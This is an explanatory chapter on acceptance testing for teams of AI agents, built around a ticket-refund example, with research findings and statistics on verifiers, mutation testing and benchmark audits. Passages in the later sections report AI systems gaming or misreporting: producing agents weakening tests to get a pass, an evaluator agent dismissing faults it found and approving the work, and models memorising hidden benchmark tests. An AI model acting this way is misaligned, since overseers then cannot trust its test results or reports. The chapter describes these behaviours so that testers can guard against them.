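**Relations between runs.** Often nobody knows the right output, or finding it is impractical. Testers call this the oracle problem, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around it in a report now online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Their method compares two related runs of the same program. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative must have the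 same square, so a tester can find some errors in a squaring program without knowing any squares. The tester can use one such relation to check any number of automatically generated tests.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the relation to the final state an agent produces. If two descriptions of a task should lead to the same booked meeting, the agent's wording and steps can differ, but the calendar must end up the same. In the ticket service, cancelling twice must leave the same final state as cancelling once, whatever the price or date, so testing this relation catches the double refund.

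That relation misses the difference in units, because a service that pays €3,600.00 once in both runs satisfies it. The relation that a ticket at twice the price earns twice the refund also misses it, since both refunds are a hundred times too large. A better relation is that Ana must not end up with more money in a run where she books and cancels than in one where she does nothing. The difference in units leaves her €3,560.00 richer and the double refund €32.00 richer, so this relation catches both faults. It would not catch a service that refunded only half the price.

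**Rubrics and human judgment.** Comparing databases can't establish whether an email is clear. A rubric divides such a judgment into questions for a language model, preferably with yes-or-no answers. For the refund email, the questions could be whether the text explains the 10% fee and whether it avoids suggesting that Ana still has a seat. Li and colleagues use rubrics alongside the state checks on 30 of their 507 tasks, to cover matters such as required disclosures. Because model judges often accept wrong work, a program should still compare the amount in the email with the amount the provider paid.

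People are slow and do not always agree, but they can notice a problem that nobody wrote down. A clinical reviewer found the three mistakes in the health-data query. People can also assess qualities that tests do not measure. Chris Lattner, known for his work on the Clang compiler, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler, and Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed.

| Oracle | Cost | Main weakness | Use in the ticket service |
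|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state comparison | Slow to prepare, almost free to run | Rejects valid outcomes that the author overlooked | Seats, payments and number of emails |
| Reference program | High unless one exists, then cheap for any number of tests | Repeats the reference's errors | Each customer's balance after random sequences of bookings |
| Relations between runs | Low, but requires knowledge of the field | Misses errors that affect both runs alike | Repeated cancellations, and booking followed by cancelling |
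| Rubric scored by a model | Low to write, with a charge for each run | Accepts wrong work and rejects right work | Wording of emails |
| Human judgment | High for every case | Slow, and reviewers may disagree | The list of conditions, and a trial of the finished service |

### Objectives with no exact answer

Some parts of a research report have right answers, even though there is no single right version of the whole. For the survey of last month's AI safety papers, a program can check that every paper exists, that its date falls within the month, and that every quotation appears in the source. "Concise" can also be checked if the user agrees to a limit, such as ten slides.

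To test coverage, the test's author can give the team a fixed collection of papers in which an expert has marked beforehand the ones that a good survey must include. The test then counts how many of the marked papers the finished slides cover. This measures how well the team selects from a known collection, which is not quite the same as how well it searches the internet.

An acceptance test can also check relations between runs. If the user rewords the request without changing its meaning, the slides should cover mostly the same papers. But these relations are less reliable for text than for bank balances. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a manual review of 937 apparent violations found that only about 60% were real errors. Most of the false alarms came from the difficulty of applying such relations to language. A broken relation is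 therefore a good reason for somebody to check a report more closely, but not to reject it automatically.

A model can then check narrow points that remain, such as whether a slide correctly states a paper's main finding, if it is given the paper. The user or an expert has to judge whether the survey is useful. It makes sense to ask them last, so that they don't spend time on slides about the wrong month. A report that passes all the automatic checks can still be poor, so the acceptance test for this kind of objective needs a person's decision.

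### Checks that the planner writes for each part

The agent that divides the work could also write a check for each part. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that does this. Its planner splits a task into subtasks, names the data that passes between them, and writes checks for each result, some in Python and some as instructions for a verifier agent. The agents that carry out the subtasks never see the original task. If a result keeps failing its checks, the planner makes a new plan.

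Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar team whose verifier agent judged each result against the subtask's instructions, without prepared checks. In both teams, GPT-4.1 planned and the smaller GPT-4o mini carried out the subtasks.

| Task set | Right answers, VeriMAP | Right answers, general verifier | Wrong but accepted, VeriMAP | Wrong but accepted, general verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
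| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 78.2% | 77.6% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 93.9% | 89.0% | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 40.5% | 28.4% | 23.0% | 71.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6% | 87.0% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

VeriMAP did better on all five sets, but its advantage depended on the planner. On the news questions, it did 10 points worse than the general verifier with o3 as the planner and 14 points worse with Claude Sonnet 4.

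The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, the general verifier's 71.6% equals its entire share of wrong results. One of the ten figures does not quite fit this reading. If this reading is correct, VeriMAP's checks let through about 39% of the wrong programs on BigCodeBench-Hard but about 94% of the wrong answers on Olympiads. Most of the Olympiads checks were also in Python, so writing checks in Python was not enough to prevent this. A planner can write a test for a program before the program exists, but for an unsolved mathematics problem it can check that the answer is a number without having the correct number to compare it with.

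One case from the study shows that a good check needs information from earlier steps. The task was to find a value of x that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of a. An agent proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The general verifier received only the step that produced the two values and accepted both. VeriMAP's check had access to the equation from the first step and rejected −2.

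In the ticket service, a planner of this kind could prevent the unit mismatch by naming the shared value "refund in cents" and checking it on both sides. It would be less likely to catch the second refund, since every individual output is correct. Planner-written checks are good for finding faults early and locating them, but they repeat any misreading in the plan. The acceptance test should therefore come from the request.

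### Scenarios that the agents never see

The agents need to know every condition they are expected to meet, but they do not need to see every scenario. As SpecBench showed, software can pass all its visible tests and still fail when its features have to work together. For the ticket service, the author could show the agents scenarios 1, 2, 5 and 6 and hold back 3, 4, 7 and 8, which combine the same conditions in less obvious ways.

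A held-out scenario should never depend on a requirement that the agents could not have known. A scenario can fairly test whether the agents refuse a late cancellation only because the author asked the concert hall and added its answer to the conditions. Without that answer, it would have been reasonable for an agent to free the seat and keep the money.

The numbers in the hidden scenarios should differ from the visible ones too. A price of €12.50, with a refund of €11.25, would expose a service that rounds to whole euros, while a price of €40.00 would not. A free ticket would be a poor choice for testing refunds, because zero is the same amount in cents and in euros.

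A scenario is no longer held out once the agents learn its details, for instance from a report explaining why it failed. The author then needs a new one, which is easy to create because the small reference program can calculate the right balances for any random sequence of bookings and cancellations.

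## Who runs the acceptance test, when, and what follows a failure

Once the conditions and scenarios are written, the team needs a fixed order for its checks and a rule for what happens when one fails. In the sequence below, one budget of money and time covers the whole run.

1. A program runs the component checks on each part as it arrives. If a part fails, the program returns it to its agent with the failed check.
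2. Once every part has passed, the program assembles the parts in a clean environment, so that the product cannot depend on files left over in an agent's workspace.
3. The program runs the integration checks. If one fails, the coordinator corrects the agreement between the parts, and the agents redo only the parts that depend on it, starting again at step 1.
4. A tester that did not build the product runs the acceptance test on it.
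5. If every condition holds, the program releases exactly the version that passed.
6. If a condition fails and the budget allows another attempt, the coordinator chooses what to repair and the work returns to step 1. All the later checks run again on the repaired version.
7. If the budget runs out, the program withholds the product and reports which conditions failed, with the evidence.

In the ticket service, an integration check at step 3 that connects the refund code to the payment code would expose the confusion between euros and cents. The double refund would probably go undetected until step 4, unless someone tested two cancellations before then.

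The overall budget is still necessary when each level has its own retry limit, because the limits multiply. Suppose four agents may each try a part three times, the team may assemble the parts three times before each acceptance test, and it may take the test three times. If every failure sends all four parts back, the agents could make 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 attempts.

### A pilot of the return paths

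The return paths in steps 1 and 3 follow VReAct, the design by Afoud and Wu that pairs each check with one level of the V-model. If a step fails its check, the system repeats that step, and if the integration check fails, it returns to the plan. The system ends with either an answer or a refusal, and it reports the level of the last rejection.

Afoud and Wu tested part of this design in a pilot study, using a small 8-billion-parameter model and five questions that each required four linked facts. Without checks, the agent answered none and kept searching until it hit a limit. With simple checks in ordinary code, such as whether the answer to a "who" question was a person or an organisation, it answered four and declined the fifth. The checked runs used about 20,700 tokens on average, 6% more than the unchecked ones.

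The checks may not have caused the improvement, because the version with checks also blocked the repetition of identical actions, and that rule alone could have stopped the endless searching. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and the rule separately.

They did not build the integration check, but one failed run shows what it is for. The plan asked for a navigator in one step, then for the explorer of "the region" found in that step. Each step returned a name that appeared in the source paragraphs, so every component check passed. A few lines of code comparing the types would have detected that the plan used a person where it needed a region.

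### Four roles

An acceptance test involves four jobs: writing the conditions, running the test, judging the result and deciding whether to block the release. Teams often give several of them to one agent, although different candidates suit different jobs.

| Role | Fixed program | Independent verifier agent | Designated lead | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the conditions | Cannot | Can draft them from the request before work begins | May fit them to its own design | Knows the purpose, but may leave parts of it unstated |
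| Runs the test | Cheap and repeatable | Can explore the product as a user would, at a cost in tokens | Knows the system, but may skip what it believes works | Slow, so best for a short final trial |
| Judges the result | Reliable for exact conditions | Useful for wording and usability, but makes mistakes | Judges partly its own work | Best at judging usefulness, though people disagree |
| Blocks the release | Applies the same rule every time | May excuse a fault it has found | Can repair the fault, but then rules on its own repair | Can weigh the harm and answer for the decision |

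For the ticket service, a verifier agent could draft the conditions and the concert hall could approve them. A program would run the scenarios and check the payments and seats, while the verifier would judge the wording of emails. The program would block any version that failed a condition. A person at the concert hall could override the block, but would have to record the reason. The designated lead would handle repairs, which fits the sepsis experiment, where appointing a lead made agents more likely to fix faults.

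Reviewers' power to block code can be of little use if their approval does not depend on test results. Insight Tech APAC (2026), a consultancy's blog, describes a review gate with this flaw. It merged code that passed as few as 12 of the team's own 38 unit tests. A separate test program with fixed rules exposed the problem.

Afoud and Wu require the program controlling the run to enforce each test verdict, because otherwise the agent could ignore a rejection and continue.

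### Keeping the test out of the producers' hands

An agent that is told a condition failed can fix the product or, if it has permission, change the test. Changing the test is often easier, and the test report shows a pass either way.

Even occasional edits to the test by the producing agents make a pass less informative. In the earlier example, the verifier had a false acceptance rate of 30%, and 82% of the results it accepted were right. If the agents weaken the test in one in five of the cases where it would have caught a fault, the false acceptance rate rises to 44%, and the share of accepted results that are right falls to 75%.

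The test files, the test data and the program that records the verdict should sit outside every producing agent's workspace. The tester should run the tests on a copy of the product, because code inside the product could otherwise interfere with them.

Tests can be wrong too. In the VReAct pilot, a model that judged plans rejected all five it saw. It repeatedly objected that a plan did not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan could do. A producer given an impossible condition like this should be able to send a written objection to whoever owns the conditions. If the owner changes a condition, the whole acceptance test should run again.

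### The repair experiments on ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues changed who makes the final decision in two agent teams and measured how often the teams succeeded. They tried new prompts and, separately, a new structure for each team.

In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive agent before they had dealt with every constraint. The prompts were revised so that only the superior agent could end a conversation and the test engineer would look for edge cases specific to the task. A new structure replaced the single pass through the phases with a loop that ends when the chief technology officer agent confirms that all reviews are satisfied, or after a maximum number of rounds.

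AG2 originally had a student agent and an assistant that could run Python. A new prompt added a section on verification. A new structure used three agents, one that reasoned without tools, one that wrote code, and a verifier. Only the verifier could end the conversation. The researchers ran each version six times on 200 school mathematics problems.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
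|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 tasks) | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompts | 34.4% (11 tasks) | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% (13 tasks) | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The rise from 8 to 13 tasks could be chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and here it is about 0.29. This test treats the two sets of results as independent, although both versions attempted the same 32 tasks. A paired comparison is most favourable to the loop if it solved the original eight tasks and five more. Even then, the probability that all five differences would point the same way by luck is

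2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which is still above the conventional threshold of 0.05. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −7 to +38 percentage points, so the loop may also have helped a great deal.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The main text credits all 15.6 points to a step that checks the high-level objective, but the appendix describes the loop. In the appendix, the test engineer's new prompt includes an instruction to verify that the software meets the customer's requirements, but the appendix does not specify whether the loop ran with the old prompts or the new ones. The loop also gave the agents more rounds of work, which could have improved the results regardless of what the reviewers checked.

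The AG2 results come from more data. With GPT-4o, the dedicated verifier raised accuracy by 4.6 points, or about nine problems in 200 (p = 0.03). With GPT-4, the gain was 0.75 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.4). The new prompt did about as well as the verifier with GPT-4o and better with GPT-4, so the experiment gives little reason to add a separate verifier on problems like these.

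Part of the improvement may come from the instruction to answer "None" when a problem lacks necessary information, rather than from verification. The new prompt and the verifier's instructions both included it, and the original prompt did not. The benchmark deliberately alters ordinary problems, and in one recorded run an agent kept explaining that its problem was unsolvable while the other agent told it to continue.

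### Anthropic's evaluator

Anthropic describes a fuller separation of roles in its system for building web applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, and a generator builds the features one at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and also tests its programming interfaces and the state of the database.

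Before coding a feature, the generator proposes what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the minimum, the work goes back to the generator.

The generator therefore helps write its own test, which is risky, but it has to commit to the test before it knows which parts will be difficult. A larger problem is that both agents work from the planner's specification, which may not match what the user wanted. Anthropic had told the planner to be ambitious, and the planner turned one sentence about a retro game maker into 16 features.

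In a comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent produced a game maker whose characters did not respond to input. The full system produced a playable one, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used only one request, and the full system also had a planner and a much longer specification, so the evaluator's contribution is unknown.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer who built the system spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and revising its instructions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) notes that people still need to calibrate the evaluator and validate its quality.

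With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the build into short stages and ran the evaluator at the end. A music production program took about four hours and $124 to build. In its first report, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the recording button captured no sound. Both features looked finished on the screen, so a test that only checked that a button was present would have missed these faults.

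### Whether a central coordinator contains errors

A coordinator could run the final check, since it already receives every agent's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the "independent" teams, a program only joined the agents' outputs. In the "centralized" teams, a coordinator divided the work, checked the results and combined them. The study found that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams.

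Those figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many results were wrong. The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent teams on 37.0% and centralized teams on 46.3%. Independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. The measure of error amplification also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for the teams' other features.

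The coordinator seemed to reduce omissions. Agents in independent teams failed to use previously established information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. But the coordinator also planned and combined the work, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from its checks.

Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. They raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% on a Minecraft planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

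### Finding the part to repair

When the acceptance test fails, the coordinator has to decide where to send the work. Researchers use the term failure attribution for tracing a failed run to its cause, and many test their methods on Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In the original study, the best method for identifying the agent was correct in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step was correct in only 14.2%.

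Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent can act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the true one, which may be close enough for a person who then reads that part of the trace.

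*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error by what would have happened otherwise. In simplified notation, the step to find is

i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i would make the run succeed.

A fault may become visible long after it begins. In the ticket service, the double refund appears on Ana's bank statement, but the fault began when the coordinator wrote the briefs. Correcting the briefs, the booking code or the refund code would have prevented the double refund. Under the definition, the error that counts is the earliest of these, which may not be the easiest to fix.

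The definition also assumes that one agent acts at a time, so it excludes teams that work in parallel. It does not fit missing checks either, because a check that never happened is not a step that can be named.

The newer benchmark Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed once an error was inserted. Its labels are more certain than those that rely on people's judgment of the cause, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution methods without giving them the reference answer, which is closer to the situation of a team whose user has supplied only a request.

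A coordinator can test whether a suspected step caused the failure by correcting it and rerunning the steps after it. A team that normally succeeds 60% of the time might have passed on the second attempt anyway, so the coordinator would need to compare several runs with and without the correction.

Failure attribution is still accurate enough to guide repairs, because a wrong guess wastes a repair round but does not lead to the release of a faulty product. It should not replace the acceptance test or be used to decide whether to trust an agent in future.

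### When an extra check is not worth its cost

Whether a check pays for itself depends mostly on how often the work is wrong. As before, e is the share of wrong results, f the false acceptance rate and t the share of right results that the check accepts. Let C be the cost of running the check, R the cost of a needless repair, and H the harm from delivering a wrong result. Leaving aside the cost of repairing real faults, the check is worthwhile if

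e(1 − f)H > C + (1 − e)(1 − t)R.

Suppose the check costs $5, a needless repair costs $20, and the check again accepts 30% of wrong results and 90% of right ones. If 40% of the work is wrong, the check pays for itself when a wrong result does more than about $22 of harm. If only 2% is wrong, the harm has to exceed about $500.

Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 fits this calculation. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. A team should therefore reconsider an expensive verifier whenever it changes the model.

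In a related result, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold concerns whether to use a team, not whether to test its work, and it has exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time, yet centralized teams did worse, at 27.8%.

Checks that run in ordinary code and take little compute are easier to justify. In the VReAct pilot, they produced eight of the nine corrections, and running them required no extra model calls. The ninth came from a model acting as a judge, which flagged that an agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line check for that fault, and they recommend doing the same for any fault a judge catches repeatedly.

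## How to find out whether the acceptance test is any good

Whether an acceptance test is worth the effort depends on how often it accepts wrong results and rejects right ones. A team can measure both rates before relying on the test by running it on products with known faults and counting how many pass, then running it on products known to be right and counting how many fail.

### Planting faults

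Software engineers call the first procedure mutation testing. They make one small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and run the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have missed the fault.

The most useful places to plant faults in an agent team are the boundaries between parts, which component checks do not cover. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. In the ticket service, a planted fault could deliver a refund request twice.

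Suppose a team makes 20 copies of a working product, plants a different fault in each, and the test catches 16. The estimated detection rate is 80%, but 20 faults are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range for a share p̂ observed in n trials:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 20, the range is 58% to 92%, so the test might miss one fault in twelve or two in five. If the team planted 100 faults and caught 80, the range would narrow to 71% to 87%.

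The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for whether the planted faults resemble the ones that agents make. Someone who writes the test and also plants the faults will tend to choose faults the test already covers, so it is better to use faults from earlier failed runs or to ask somebody who has not seen the test to choose them.

The team should also look at the four misses one by one. If all four involve a missing permission check, the test doesn't detect that kind of fault, which the 80% average doesn't show. Other misses may be harmless. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often worked out the right value from context when a tool returned a wrong one. If two of the four missed faults never affected the product, the test caught 16 of the 18 that did.

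### What ordinary tests miss

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten agent teams running on GPT-4.1 mini. They used 14 kinds of change, such as removing a handover between agents, making a tool return errors, lifting a restriction on a tool, or deleting an agent's instructions. They then compared three simple ways of choosing tests.

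| Tests chosen | All faults | Faulty tools | Removed restrictions | Forbidden tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those within two handovers of the first agent | 73% | 73% | 28% | 56% |
| A random tenth | 51% | 11% | 19% | 40% |
| One or two ordinary tasks per agent | 56% | 26% | 20% | 50% |

In the first three columns, a fault counts as caught if the outcome or the sequence of steps changed. The last column covers only faults that led an agent to make a tool call the original design forbids. A fourth set, with a test for every agent, tool, handover and restriction, caught every fault, but only because the researchers left out any fault it could not reveal.

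These figures probably overstate how well the tests work, because an acceptance test that checks only the final state would miss a fault that changed only the steps. Many of the missed faults in the column on removed restrictions could do no harm, because in this setup removing a restriction did not by itself let the agent use the tool. The forbidden calls matter more. Ordinary tasks seldom give an agent a reason to do something forbidden, so a test has to include a request for it, such as a customer asking the agent that answers general questions to change a seat.

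Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a fault as caught if at least two runs departed from the system's usual behaviour. An unmodified system can meet that criterion by chance. If it departs from its usual behaviour in 30% of runs, at least two runs out of three will do so 22% of the time. A team that uses this method should therefore also test some copies of the system with no planted fault, to find out how many catches are due to chance.

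### Running the test on right results

To measure how often the test wrongly rejects correct products, a team needs several correct products that work in different ways. If the test rejects 1 of 20, the estimated wrongful rejection rate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 24%.

Checking an acceptance test takes more than one correct product, because a test can fit one product so closely that it rejects other correct ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) from other agent runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of the wrong patches and accepting 76% of the right ones.

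A common way to check a new test is to confirm that it fails on the faulty code and passes on one reference fix. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did this for 59% of the issues, but they also judged every other patch correctly for only 9% of the issues, and no other model did better. Some of these errors may be disagreements about behaviour that the issue left open. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, and in one case those tests checked the order of some addresses although the issue did not mention order.

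Making a test stricter can also introduce errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generates wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests, then adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. But the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were faulty and had to be revised or removed. After changing an acceptance test, the team should rerun it on both the faulty and the correct products.

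### How many runs are enough

If the product behaves the same way every time, passing each scenario once may be enough to accept that copy. A single pass is much weaker evidence about a product that contains a language model, or about whether the team of agents will build the next product correctly.

Let R be the probability that a run succeeds. If runs are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence after n runs without a failure, n must be large enough that a less reliable system would rarely have done as well:

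Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R.

For R = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs. By the same formula, one successful run supports a claim of only 5% reliability.

| Reliability | Runs without failure needed to claim it | Chance of eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 43% |
| 95% | 59 | 66% |
| 99% | 299 | 92% |

A system that succeeds nine times out of ten will more often than not fail at least once in eight runs. If the team wants to allow one failure and still claim 95%, it needs 93 runs and must decide on that allowance before it starts. Otherwise it could keep adding runs until the results happened to look good.

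The independence assumption fails if one run affects the next, for example by leaving a booking in the database. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reset the starting state before every attempt and gave each attempt its own tool session. Runs can also fail together because an outside service is down or because they all use the same faulty plan.

The 59 runs must also represent the work that the claim is about. If they all repeat one scenario, they show nothing about the others. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of tasks in all twenty attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them every time. Instead, it succeeded reliably on some tasks and usually failed on others. Qwen3.8-27B was more erratic, completing 89% of tasks at least once in twenty attempts but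 only 11% every time.

To estimate repeated success on one scenario, a team can run it n times and count the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimate for k successes out of k as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate for eight out of eight is 35%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, which is too high on average because chance errors in the 90% do not cancel out when raised to a power.

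Averages over many tasks vary from run to run too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which in theory makes their choice of words deterministic, did not remove the variation. If a change to a team raises its score by two points in a single evaluation, the team may not have improved.

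### What audits of coding benchmarks found

The best evidence on how tests go wrong comes from coding benchmarks, because many people have examined them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, which come from the change that originally fixed the issue. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

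OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so correct solutions that used another name failed, even though that name wasn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

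The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model often failed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the flawed problems make up about 16.4% of all 500. That is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Auditing only problems the model often failed also makes overly strict tests easier to find than overly lenient ones, because lenient tests let wrong solutions pass.

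OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers most often chose lenient tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

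*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked only for tests that were too strict, but covered every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Two models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both classified its tests as too strict. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for those two error rates leaves the estimate for Verified at about 23%. The known cases were unusually clear, however, so the pair may do worse on others.

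Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests and rerun 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% of them passed. The share that were correct may be lower, because loosening a sound test also lets wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

These benchmarks took their tests from one finished solution, which probably explains much of the strictness. An acceptance test written from the user's request before work begins avoids that source of error, but its author can still mistake a personal preference for a requirement.

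### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Code can pass a sound test and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have merged only about half of the model-written patches that passed the tests.

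Some of their objections were about style, and others were about patches that broke other code or did not fix the problem. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The result therefore does not show that half of the passing patches malfunctioned.

The maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, far fewer than the audits would suggest. The sample is small (Wilson interval 1% to 18%), and the models were weaker than those of late 2026. Weak models usually fail because their patches are wrong, so the strictness of the tests makes no difference. As agents improve, faults in the tests will cause a larger share of their remaining failures.

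Maintainers also make mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

### How a test loses its value

A test can get worse even if nobody changes it or cheats. In the example with 20 planted faults, suppose these are the only faults the agents ever make, and they learn from failure reports to avoid the 16 that the test catches. The products improve, but every product that is still faulty contains one of the other four faults, and the test accepts them all. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 100%.

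The decline is faster when somebody searches for versions that score well. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA, a program for tuning agents, produced strong gains on a first set of tasks, but those gains carried over weakly or not at all to a second set. The SpecBench compiler made of stored answers is an extreme case of the same process.

Models can also learn a test's contents in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Faulty tests of this kind favor models that remember such details over more skilled models that don't. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges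 that a hidden test on musical harmony checks, although the task's instructions contain none of them.

Reusing a test does not always ruin it. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that researchers reused some older benchmarks for decades with little sign of overfitting, but considers the risk much greater for language models because they train on so much of the internet. A private acceptance test for one ticket service is unlikely to appear in training data. Its contents are more likely to reach the agents through failure reports, shared folders or scenarios copied from an earlier project.

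**Refreshing the test** exposes agents that have learned particular answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers recreated a well-known set of school mathematics problems. New names and prices are easy to generate, but a test that changes only these still misses the same kinds of fault. Covering a new kind of fault takes an author's time, and the team then has to measure both error rates again. Scores from the old and new versions are also not directly comparable.

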